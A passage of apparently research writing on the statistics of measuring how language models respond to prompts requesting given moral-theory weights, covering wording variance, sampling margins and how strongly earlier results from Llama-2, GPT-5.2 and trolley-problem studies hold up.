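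Suppose theory weights are equally sensitive to wording, and a tester writes one prompt for 60% and a differently worded one for 70%. The difference due to wording alone then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. Adding the sampling error for 1,000 independent answers gives

√(7.1² + 2.1²) = 7.4 points

and a margin of about 15, so a 10-point rise proves nothing. If the tester instead spreads the 1,000 answers at each setting over ten wordings, the wording error falls to 7.1/√10, or 2.2 points. The margin shrinks to about 6, and a 10-point rise stands out.

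Using the same wordings at both settings would hardly have helped to cancel the wording error here, because the gap between GPT-5.2's rates under the two opposite cues was 6.5 points in one wording and 25.9 in another. However, the gap had the same sign in all eleven wordings. A tester can therefore be more confident about the direction of an effect than about its size, which makes monotonicity easier to establish than calibration.

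As a final check, the tester can run the whole analysis on two batches of answers from the same setting. Any difference detected between them must be a false alarm.

Some earlier results are well above this floor. For example, Llama-2's share of utilitarian names rose by 66 points between requests for 40% and 60%, far more than rewording is likely to explain. The trolley verdicts that Ding and colleagues collected are weaker evidence. Naming utilitarianism had a 16-point effect, which is larger than sampling error but about the same as the average effect of one of Blandfort's cues. Naming deontology had a 3-point effect, well within its sampling margin of about 7 points.
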